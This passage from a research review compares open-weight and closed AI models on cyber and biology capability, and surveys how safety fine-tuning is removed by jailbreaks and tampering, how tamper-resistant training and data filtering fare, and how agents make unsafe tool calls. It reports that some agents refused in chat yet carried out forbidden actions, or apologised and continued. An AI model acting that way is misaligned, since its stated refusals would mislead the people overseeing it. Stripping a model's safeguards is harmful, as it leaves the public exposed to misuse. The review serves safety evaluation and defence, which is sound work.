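Barry's article on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index gives a lag of six to seven months, compared with CAISI's four. Estimates for 2026 mostly fall between four and eight months, depending on the model and the tests.

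### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss compared models on dangerous biology tasks directly, but it is more than a year old and did not express the difference in months. AISI warns against extending its cybersecurity results to other fields. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 did not check whether the answers were right, so it does not estimate capability.

General science exams are the nearest substitute. On GPQA-Diamond, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5, the highest score in the comparison. On FrontierScience, which includes olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%, each with a standard error of about three points. These gaps are much smaller than the one on ExploitBench.

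Open-weight models may be closer to the frontier in scientific knowledge than in hacking, or the exams may be too easy to separate the best models. CAISI's May results on FrontierScience give some support to the second explanation. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, scored 74%, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 scored 72%. A test that can't distinguish those two can't reliably measure how far open-weight models lag. Neither exam measures practical laboratory skill, which a person trying to cause harm would also need help with.

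### What makes the lag look longer

Several problems lower the scores of open-weight models in particular, which makes the gap to the frontier look larger than it is. Japan's AI Safety Institute found an extreme case when it tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. The model first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, below its predecessor's 2.80, 日本時事新聞 reports. The institute's staff checked the records and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that grades an exploit in 32 of the 41 tasks, so even a working exploit would have earned no points in those tasks.

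The staff then changed three settings that controlled how the harness handled the model's reasoning between steps. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, almost fourteen times the first result, with the same weights and tasks. GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. If the institute had published the first figures, readers would have concluded that Z.ai's new model was worse at hacking than the old one.

The next table collects ExploitBench scores from different evaluators, converted to percentages of the maximum where necessary.

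| Evaluator | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| Japan's institute, revised settings | 21.0% | 52.1% | Not rerun |
| CAISI | 21.4% | About 61% | 38.1% |
| UK AISI and CAISI | 24% | Not tested | Not reported |
| Z.ai | Not reported | 54.4% | Not reported |

Once the settings were right, the evaluators broadly agreed on GLM-5.3's level, but they still differed by up to nine points.

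Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. Too little of it lowers any model's score, but the effect is probably larger for open-weight models, because the evaluator has to set up the model as well as the test. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models it tested and says it probably underestimated them slightly as a result. The wording of instructions can also affect scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

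Hosts often compress large models to save memory, storing each weight with fewer digits, which can make the models less capable. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers. CAISI then repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results, which suggests that compression did little damage. But both tests consist of exam questions, so they might not reveal small errors that build up over an agent's 300 messages.

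UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, and its hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests. They had to base its overall cybersecurity score on ExploitBench alone, so the score has a wider margin of error than those of the other models. It may also understate K3's ability, because ExploitBench tests only how well a model exploits flaws, and K3 may have been better at finding them, as GLM-5.3 was.

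A limit on tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) can also understate what an open-weight model offers, because many of these models are cheap to run. AISI estimates that a full run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. One Opus run therefore cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. The extra runs would help only if DeepSeek sometimes succeeded, and on average it did not get as far as the older and cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI also raised the limit on its short tasks twentyfold, to 50 million tokens, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before.

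### What makes the lag look shorter

Refusals by the closed model make the open-weight model seem to have caught up. Switching off the closed model's filters leaves its trained refusals in place, and each refused task counts as a failure, so the model looks less capable than it is. Refusals by an open-weight model make the lag look longer instead, but evaluators can often get around them. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, AISI repeated those tasks a few times.

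Evaluators without special access must test closed models with the filters on. Comparing those scores with an unfiltered open-weight model's scores can hide a real capability gap, or even make the open-weight model look more capable when it is not. Scores for the same closed model with and without its filters should therefore not appear on the same capability chart.

Developers' choice of benchmarks can make the lag look several months shorter. DeepSeek's published results suggested that V4 Pro equalled closed models released about two months earlier, while CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months from its own tests. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them were not public, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained for those two. Likewise, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly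 weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

Public tests can also leak into training data, and cutting off internet access during a test does not stop a model from recalling what it learned. ExploitBench uses known flaws, and 日本時事新聞 reports the Japanese institute's warning that a model may have seen the fixes, or even working attacks, during training. Irregular found direct evidence of such recall in a separate test, in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. According to Pogorelec, code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. In some runs it gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported something the model had already found.

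Closed models also use memorised code, so memorisation inflates scores for both kinds of model. It may still favour the open-weight model in an estimate of the lag, because the matching method compares a newer open-weight model with an older closed one, and the newer model has had more time to train on published solutions. Private tests with newly written tasks avoid most of this advantage.

Allowing repeated attempts raises every score and helps the weaker model most in relative terms. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs, while the best closed model did so in seven. If these are the true success rates and the runs are independent, K3 would have a 27% chance of at least one success in three attempts, and the closed model would have a 97% chance. In ten attempts, the chances would be 65% and nearly 100%. The ratio between the two models' chances falls from 7 with one attempt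 to about 1.5 with ten, although neither model has improved.

Allowing several attempts is reasonable when an attacker needs only one success, but scores that use different rules are not directly comparable. CAISI's score of about 61% for GLM-5.3 took the best of three attempts at each task, according to 日本時事新聞, while the Japanese institute's 52.1% came from one attempt. Z.ai combined the abilities shown across three versions of each task, according to its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*. The scoring rules therefore probably account for part of the spread in the table.

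### Chance and grading errors

Single runs and small samples make small differences meaningless, though they don't bias results in a particular direction. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of under 1% to about 45% for its true success rate. Seven successes in ten give an interval of 35% to 93%. Because the two ranges overlap, the number of completed attacks is weak evidence of a gap on its own, but the average of 17 steps against 28.5 supports it. AISI's short tasks include only eight at the expert level, so each one moves the score at that level by 12.5 percentage points.

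AI judges matter less for hacking than for most other subjects, because a program can check whether the model found the hidden text, or run the exploit and check its effects. Written answers in biology and other sciences are harder to check automatically, and CAISI had an AI model grade the short answers in FrontierScience.

A judge that randomly fails some good answers and passes some bad ones narrows the measured gap between models. If it misgrades 5% of each, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 18. A judge that scores a certain style of answer too highly could widen or narrow the gap, depending on which model writes in that style. Researchers usually check a judge by having people grade a sample of the same answers.

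## What safety fine-tuning changes and how durable it is

Safety fine-tuning makes a model more likely to refuse requests that resemble the ones in its training. The developer shows the model harmful requests together with the refusals it wants, and adjusts the weights until similar requests get similar answers. Most of the knowledge and skill the model gained in the main training run, such as in chemistry or programming, remains. This is why a short jailbreak could more than double DeepSeek 3.2's harm score in Yildirim's tests without changing the weights.

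People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues.

### Where refusals come from

Researchers suspected early on that fine-tuning leaves a model's underlying abilities largely unchanged. A 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), describes fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around those abilities. A little more training can then bring back an ability that fine-tuning had hidden.

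In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in the chat models of the time rose and fell with a single pattern of internal activity, which they called a direction. The same year, Qi and colleagues argued in *Safety alignment should be made more than just a few tokens deep* that safety training mostly affected the first few words of an answer. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues reported that signs of whether a request is harmful appear in a model's internal activity by the end of the request, while signs of whether the model will refuse appear just before the answer begins.

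More recent work has used this distinction to study what happens when a model loses its refusals by accident. Companies that adapt open-weight models to their business usually train them on harmless examples. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 such adaptations of eight open-weight chat models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

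Fine-tuning on collections of general instructions and answers usually weakened refusals, while fine-tuning on maths problems and medical exam questions rarely did. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 34% to 84% after training on the general collections, and at most 1.4% after training on the maths or medical questions. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change compliance by as much as 26 percentage points. A company therefore can't assume that harmless training data will keep its adapted model safe.

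A model that refuses less might no longer distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally, or it might still distinguish them and act on the difference less often. The refusal rate looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, Cao and colleagues used probes, which are simple formulas that turn a model's internal activity into a harmfulness score for each request. They fitted the probes to the original models and applied them unchanged to the adapted ones, then measured how far apart the scores for harmful and harmless requests were:

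separation = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of the scores

Retention is the separation after fine-tuning divided by the separation before, so a value of 1 means nothing was lost. At the last word of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, median retention was 0.87 in models whose refusals had not weakened and 0.38 in those whose refusals had. In the second group, the difference between the average scores had shrunk to 0.53 of its original size and the spread had grown by a factor of 1.30. Together these changes give a retention of about 0.41, close to the measured median.

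Any fine-tuning disturbs a model's activity just before it answers, so some loss of separation there was expected. Cao and colleagues checked for this effect with a second probe, which distinguished only long requests from short ones. This probe retained 0.58 of its separation in the weakened models and tracked refusals much less closely than the harmfulness probe did.

Harmless fine-tuning thus seems to leave the internal distinction intact but weaken its connection to the answer. To restore refusals, a developer would need to repair that connection but not reteach the model which requests are harmful. However, a probe shows only what information the model's internal activity contains, and the model may not use all of it. The largest model in the study also had 32 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

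### Why refusals may not carry over to tools

In tests by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-4o attempted far more harmful tasks as a browser agent than as a chatbot. Among the models tested, the increase was smallest for the closed Claude 3 Opus and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, which attempted 11% and 10% of the tasks as browser agents. An agent has to refuse by not acting, but some agents in the study wrote an apology and then carried on with the task.

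Kumar and colleagues suggest two reasons why refusal training carries over poorly from chat to agents. The training tends to use short requests, while an agent also reads long descriptions of web pages and a record of its own earlier actions. The training data probably also contain few of the harmful tasks that agents can do. Length alone probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because adding a long web page before a chat request clearly raised compliance in only one of the eight models.

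Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, propose that models write text and choose tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mainly shaped how they write text. Their clearest example is GPT-5.2, a closed model, which redacted personal data in its written reply but passed the same data in full to a tool. They note that confirming the idea would require looking inside the models.

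Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) did this with five open-weight models in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, with one version of each for chat and others for a model with tools. A program then checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected records. The last column of the table covers only requests the model had refused in chat.

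| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen's refusals in chat predicted little about its actions. It made an unsafe tool call for 54% of all harmful requests and for 52% of those it had refused in chat, which implies a rate of about 62% for those it had accepted. For Llama, the rates were 23% for refused requests and, by the same calculation, 48% for accepted ones, so its chat refusals were a better guide to its actions. Command R's low figure partly reflects how rarely it used tools. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

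The refusal direction from the 2024 work explained part of the problem. Activity along it was lower with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and low activity predicted unsafe calls fairly well in all five. When Gupta and colleagues restored the activity to its chat level, this prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, but mostly the model just stopped using tools. In Qwen and Gemma, the direction did not control refusals as Arditi and colleagues had described, even in chat. A single direction therefore does not fully explain refusal, at least in these models.

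The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools, so both the wording and the setting changed. Both also changed between the malicious requests and the exploit tasks that CAISI gave GLM-5.2.

More refusal training in chat is not a reliable way to stop harmful tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small experiment in which models were trained on written refusals and then tested on tool calls. In three cases the refusals carried over to some extent, and the models still made 95% to 99% of the harmless calls. In other cases, two models also stopped calling tools for harmless requests, and a third produced garbled calls. Each result comes from a single training run.

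### The Safety Gap Toolkit

If refusals are a thin layer over intact abilities, removing them should raise compliance and leave knowledge unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this in July 2025 on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. They compared each model as released with copies from which they had removed the safeguards, using this measure:

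effective dangerous capability = accuracy on proxy questions × compliance rate

The accuracy scores come from nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The toolkit takes the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a tendency to refuse barely affects the result. For compliance, an AI grader judged the answers to 1,111 openly dangerous questions.

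Accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion, and it hardly changed when the safeguards were gone. Most models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions as released, and with up to 95% afterwards. If both the smallest and the largest Llama complied with 95%, their scores would be:

1 billion parameters: 0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 0.52

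405 billion parameters: 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

With a compliance rate of 5%, the scores would be about 0.03 and 0.04. Tests of the released versions therefore hide nearly all of the difference between a small model and a large one. Dombrowski and colleagues call the increase after removal the "safety gap" and found that it grew with model size in both families. The safety gap is the difference between a model and an altered copy of itself, not between open-weight and closed models.

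The product is a rough measure. It assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it overstates the danger if this is wrong. It also counts lucky guesses, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would score 0.25 on questions with four options. And multiple-choice accuracy can miss damage to a model. An AI judge rated some of the altered copies' answers to simple trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, even though their multiple-choice scores had barely moved.

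Llama 3.3 70B was an exception because, before modification, it complied much more often than the other Llama models. The Llama and Qwen models in the study are now old, and none had special protection against tampering. Developers rarely publish tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues knew of only one for a frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss.

### TamperBench

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against tampering. They tried nine kinds of alteration on each model, some deliberately harmful and some of the harmless sort a business might make, and searched for the settings that did the most damage. An AI grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they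 were.

An altered model counted only if it lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that started at 45%, for example, could fall to 40.5%. This limit excludes models that comply with every request but have become too weak to help much. Without it, the most compliant version of Qwen3-8B scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

Within the limit, all 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74, including the hardened ones. The ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller trial, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, so its larger size did not protect it. As released, Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 and refused few harmful requests.

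Harmless fine-tuning weakened safeguards less than deliberate tampering did. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 after the harmless alterations and 0.85 after the malicious ones. Fine-tuning can therefore accidentally make a model considerably more compliant with harmful requests, but most of the danger comes from people who set out to remove the safeguards.

The two studies are only partly independent, because FAR.AI staff worked on both and both used the same grader, StrongREJECT, which does not check whether harmful answers are correct. Compliance rose so much in both studies that grader errors are unlikely to explain much of the increase, but neither study tested a frontier model.

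### Training that resists tampering

Several teams have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. One approach simulates tampering during safety training and rewards the model for staying safe afterwards. Another, called circuit breaking, scrambles the internal activity that harmful material produces, so the model cannot give a useful answer. A third, unlearning, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge after the main training run.

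Developers often report that such defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small update to the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences withstood several hundred steps when other teams tested them. The outside figure is probably more reliable, because a defence's developers can test only the attacks they think of, and results can depend heavily on the attacker's settings.

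Of the five hardened models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the most effective used TAR, a method that simulates tampering. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any tampering, the hardened model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original, a loss few developers would accept for so little protection. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

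Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. After some adjustment, one defence, Booster, reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against a much weaker version of one attack. Against the full-strength version, the score was at least 0.82 whatever the defence's settings. Defences of this kind might therefore help when a small amount of harmful material gets into otherwise ordinary training data.

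### Leaving knowledge out

Filtering the training data limits what a model learns, so it offers some protection even when the model no longer refuses harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents that might relate to biological threats. Their stricter filter searched for suspicious terms and removed 8% to 9% of the documents. A second version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored some of them.

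The filtered models knew much less about the excluded subjects. When they had to judge each answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated tests did not fall. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards O'Brien and colleagues added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

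O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount". Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. They expect suitable training material to be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that the harmless dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create. Nobody has yet measured how much the difficulty of obtaining training material would hinder a real attacker.

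Circuit breaking stopped unaltered models from using dangerous text supplied with the question. Filtering cannot do this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology, which did not help and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

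Filtering also does not teach a model to refuse. Earlier teams that removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that technical knowledge depends on precise facts from a few documents, whereas a model needs no rare knowledge to be abusive or agree to a harmful request. If they are right, filtering can limit capability in some subjects but cannot replace refusal training.

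Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual words and phrases from training data so that the rest of a useful document can stay. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. After this filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging, though even the largest was much smaller than frontier models.

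After the same refusal training, filtered models trained without the medical words refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. Models trained without whole medical documents did worse and refused many ordinary questions too. Rathi and Radford think the first group had learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar material. This works for refusing a whole subject, but the models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily permit some branches and block others.

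In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them at regular intervals during the main training run to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how many million tokens of medical articles each model had to train on before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Documents filtered | Words filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, with suppression during training |
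|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Compared with filtering documents alone, suppression made the largest model about 20 times as hard to retrain and the smallest about three times as hard. Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest model, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. The absolute amounts are tiny, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the roughly 20.6 billion the largest model was trained on.

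These figures need not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models withstood 300 million tokens, because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured when a model could predict medical articles again, which may partly reflect the articles' style and vocabulary, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialist questions. O'Brien and colleagues also used larger models and filtered a different subject. The number of tokens a safeguard withstands therefore means little unless we know which test defined failure.

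All these methods make models somewhat worse at neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford's word filter slightly lowered scores in biology, and Glarou and Jaggi's suppression made their largest model somewhat worse at biology questions than filtering documents alone did. A closed provider can make up for part of the loss by giving trusted users a model connected to a database of the missing material. The developer of an open-weight model can't limit such a database to trusted users once others have copies of the model and the database.

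A developer must also choose its filter before the main training run, and Casper and colleagues warn that the developer may not find out that the filter failed until the run ends. Fixing it could then mean training the whole model again. Refusal training takes much less compute to repeat, which helps explain why developers rely on it even though it is easy to undo.

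## Explanations for the gap, premise by premise

People who expect open-weight models to remain riskier than closed ones usually argue in four steps:

1. Safety fine-tuning changes what a model is willing to do, not what it can do.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can undo the change.
3. Closed models have further safeguards outside the weights.
4. The gap will therefore persist however well developers tune open-weight models.

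The premises are fairly well supported, but the conclusion is about the gap after removal. Yildirim, CAISI and most other evaluators measured the gap between models as released, which needs a different explanation.

### Willingness and ability

Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from jailbreaks and altered copies, which bring back abilities that refusals had hidden. Training in the other direction gives a similar result. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* describes a method that gives an agent an explicit refusal tool and trains it when to use it. With this training, the small open-weight Qwen2.5-7B refused 87% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks, up from 74%, and its harm score halved from 0.18 to 0.09. Its average score on the tasks it still accepted fell only from 0.58 to 0.52. The formula for the harm score shows how much each change contributed:

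before training: (1 − 0.74) × 0.58 ≈ 0.15

after training: (1 − 0.87) × 0.52 ≈ 0.07

if only refusals had changed: (1 − 0.87) × 0.58 ≈ 0.08

Extra refusals account for about nine-tenths of the predicted drop. The model became less willing, and hardly less able.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) found a similar split between open-weight and closed models. It tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version the agent should carry out and one it should not. The eleven closed and six open-weight models did almost equally well on the versions they should carry out, but the closed models were right 9.4 percentage points more often on the others. If the two groups were equal, a difference that large would appear in about 4% of such comparisons.

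Knowing when to stop is arguably an ability too, which counts against the premise. An agent in SEAM that has lost track of a pregnancy recorded three screens earlier can't take it into account, however cautious its training has made it. But if restraint were simply more of the same skill, a model that succeeded at one version of a task in *AgentAbstain* should also tend to succeed at the other. The correlation was close to zero or slightly negative for every model, at −0.24 for GPT-5.1 and −0.18 for the open-weight GLM-5. The premise is safest for openly malicious requests, because the model has little to work out.

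Another objection is that leaving knowledge out of the training data limits a model's ability. This is true, and it weakens the conclusion, because a developer who can't make refusals last may still be able to keep a model from learning a whole field. But it doesn't refute the premise, which is about fine-tuning.

### Who removes the safeguards

The second premise is about what people can do, but most people will never do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, says safeguards are "much easier to remove" from open-weight models but that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove them. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint similarly says in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that criminals want to use AI on a large scale but don't yet have the skill, and that much of the AI-written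 attack code researchers find in use is poor.

However, one skilled person can do the work for everyone else by uploading the altered copy, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of such copies. Hardware still limits who can run the largest models privately, but less than it did. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the 816-billion-parameter model on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

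For some tasks, there are no refusals to remove. As released, GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit tasks. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only prompts and did not modify the weights.

### Safeguards outside the weights

Open-weight release leaves a developer with fewer safeguards, and UK AISI considers the loss greatest in fields such as cybersecurity. In August 2026 Ajay Agarwal of Anzen Research was auditing Kimi K3 and comparing it with other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which involved sending questions about dangerous biology through OpenAI's API. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that about two days later OpenAI revoked the audit's access key for "prohibitive biological use". Until then the API had answered the questions, and Agarwal found no reply that OpenAI had blocked or cut short for that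 reason. Nobody could have revoked access to a downloaded model, so the case supports the premise. But it also shows that the outer safeguards of closed models have limits, because OpenAI acted after the questions had been answered and the user it cut off was a safety researcher.

Open-weight models can also make closed ones easier to attack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious users may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models that would be harder to find while a provider was monitoring them. A provider can still fix a weakness once it notices the attack.

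Many users of open-weight models can build the missing protections themselves. OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check text against a policy the user supplies. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives and whether it runs in an isolated environment. Such protections reduce accidents and misuse by a company's customers more than deliberate misuse by whoever runs the model, because a hospital or a bank has good reason to use them and someone planning an attack does not.

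### What the argument leaves unexplained

The conclusion follows only if the closed model's safeguards hold and the open-weight model is skilled enough to do harm once its own safeguards are gone. Closed weights alone don't guarantee that safeguards hold, since Gemini 3 Flash, with its provider's safeguards in place, scored higher for harm than DeepSeek 3.2. Filtering the training data may leave an open-weight model without the skill to do harm in some subjects. The phrase "however well developers tune" is therefore roughly right about refusal training but too strong about safeguards in general.

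The larger problem is that nobody had removed safeguards from the models in most of these tests. DeepSeek 3.2 refused fewer tasks than Claude Opus 4.5 with its weights exactly as DeepSeek published them, so the ability to alter those weights can't be the direct cause.

Removability could contribute to the gap indirectly if developers put less effort into safeguards that anyone can strip out. At least two companies have instead made an extra effort. Meta gave Muse Spark Open "additional safety post-training" because its weights would be public. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the company tested the model as a chatbot, a use it advises against, because users of an open model might try it. These cases don't show how common such effort is, but developers evidently don't always neglect refusals when safeguards can be removed.

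### Chinese open-weight models and American closed ones

Most comparisons can't show whether openness contributes much to the gap as released, because nearly all the closed models in them are American and most of the strong open-weight ones are Chinese. All eleven closed models in *AgentAbstain* come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese evaluators have had the same problem. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered 13 open-weight models, eight of them Chinese, and five closed models, all American.

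*RefusalBench*, a public leaderboard of 22 models, has a better mix. It gave each model 47 prompts about biological research at each of three levels of risk, and repeated every prompt five times. A separate set of 75 runs used clearly dangerous prompts that a model should always refuse. The leaderboard's main score is the refusal rate on the clearly dangerous prompts minus the rate on the harmless ones. Adding the harmless rate to that score gives the refusal rate on the clearly dangerous prompts, shown in the first column of figures below.

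| Model | Developer's country | Weights | Refused clearly dangerous prompts | Refused dual-use prompts | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | Closed | 100% | 100% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | US | Closed | 100% | 88% | 58% |
| Grok 4.20 | US | Closed | 100% | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | Closed | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | US | Closed | 10% | 42% | 4% |
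| Amazon Nova Pro | US | Closed | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | Open | 93% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | Open | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | Open | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | Open | 100% | 95% | 91% |
| GLM-5 | China | Open | 73% | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | China | Open | 48% | 9% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | Open | 1% | 1% | 0% |

Neither a model's openness nor its country of origin predicts much about how often it refuses the clearly dangerous prompts. Refusal rates range from 9% to 100% for closed models and from 1% to 100% for open-weight ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra refused nearly all the dangerous prompts and none of the harmless ones, so it separated the two better than the Claude and GPT models did. Mistral Large 3, a French model, refused almost nothing, as did DeepSeek V3.2, so weak refusals are not limited to Chinese models. Both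 results favour differences between developers as the explanation.

A gap does appear on the dual-use prompts. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 refused at least 82% of them, while every open-weight model in the table except Kimi K2.6 refused 18% or less. Similarly, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests but then helped build exploits. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, refused only 17% of the dual-use prompts, so here too refusal rates depend on the company.

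The figures cover only written answers, not the work of agents, and the closed models' results may include the effects of their providers' filters. One panel of AI judges graded most of the models, but a different panel graded Opus 4.8 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. GPT-5.4 Mini unexpectedly refused the dual-use prompts more often than the clearly dangerous ones, which suggests that the small set of dangerous prompts doesn't represent dangerous requests in general.

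### Pairs from the same developer

Comparing open-weight and closed models from the same company is cleaner, since the company's policies are more likely to be the same for both. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b considerably less safe as an agent than the closed GPT-5.2, and attributes the difference to the safety training of closed models.

This is some of the best evidence that openness matters when the developer stays the same, but it is far from conclusive, because GPT-5.2 is newer and more capable, and OpenAI can run filters around it. gpt-oss-120b also refused nearly all AgentHarm tasks in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, so its weakness depends on the kind of task.

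Meta's models could make a closer pair. The company first released Muse Spark as the closed model behind its Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* finds that, before safeguards, the model's chemical and biological abilities were likely to reach the company's "high risk" category. It describes several layers of protection that made the release acceptable, and reports that Muse Spark complied with fewer requests for help with cyberattacks than similar models did.

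In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it calls "the open-weight version of Muse Spark". Meta reports strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured and says the model met its thresholds for release. An independent test of both versions on the same harmful tasks would show what users of the downloaded model lose. The test would have to use the closed version that matches the open one, because Meta has updated Muse Spark several times.

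Companies don't choose at random which models to open. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta intends to keep Muse Wonder, its more advanced model, proprietary. If companies open their second-best models, the gap between one company's open and closed models also reflects differences in capability, and perhaps in how much care the company took with each.

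Amazon's releases have the same drawback. *RefusalBench* includes the closed Nova Pro but not Ergo, the much newer model whose weights Amazon published in December. In its own coding test, Amazon (2026) found that Ergo outperformed the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so Nova Pro would be a poor stand-in for a closed version of Ergo.

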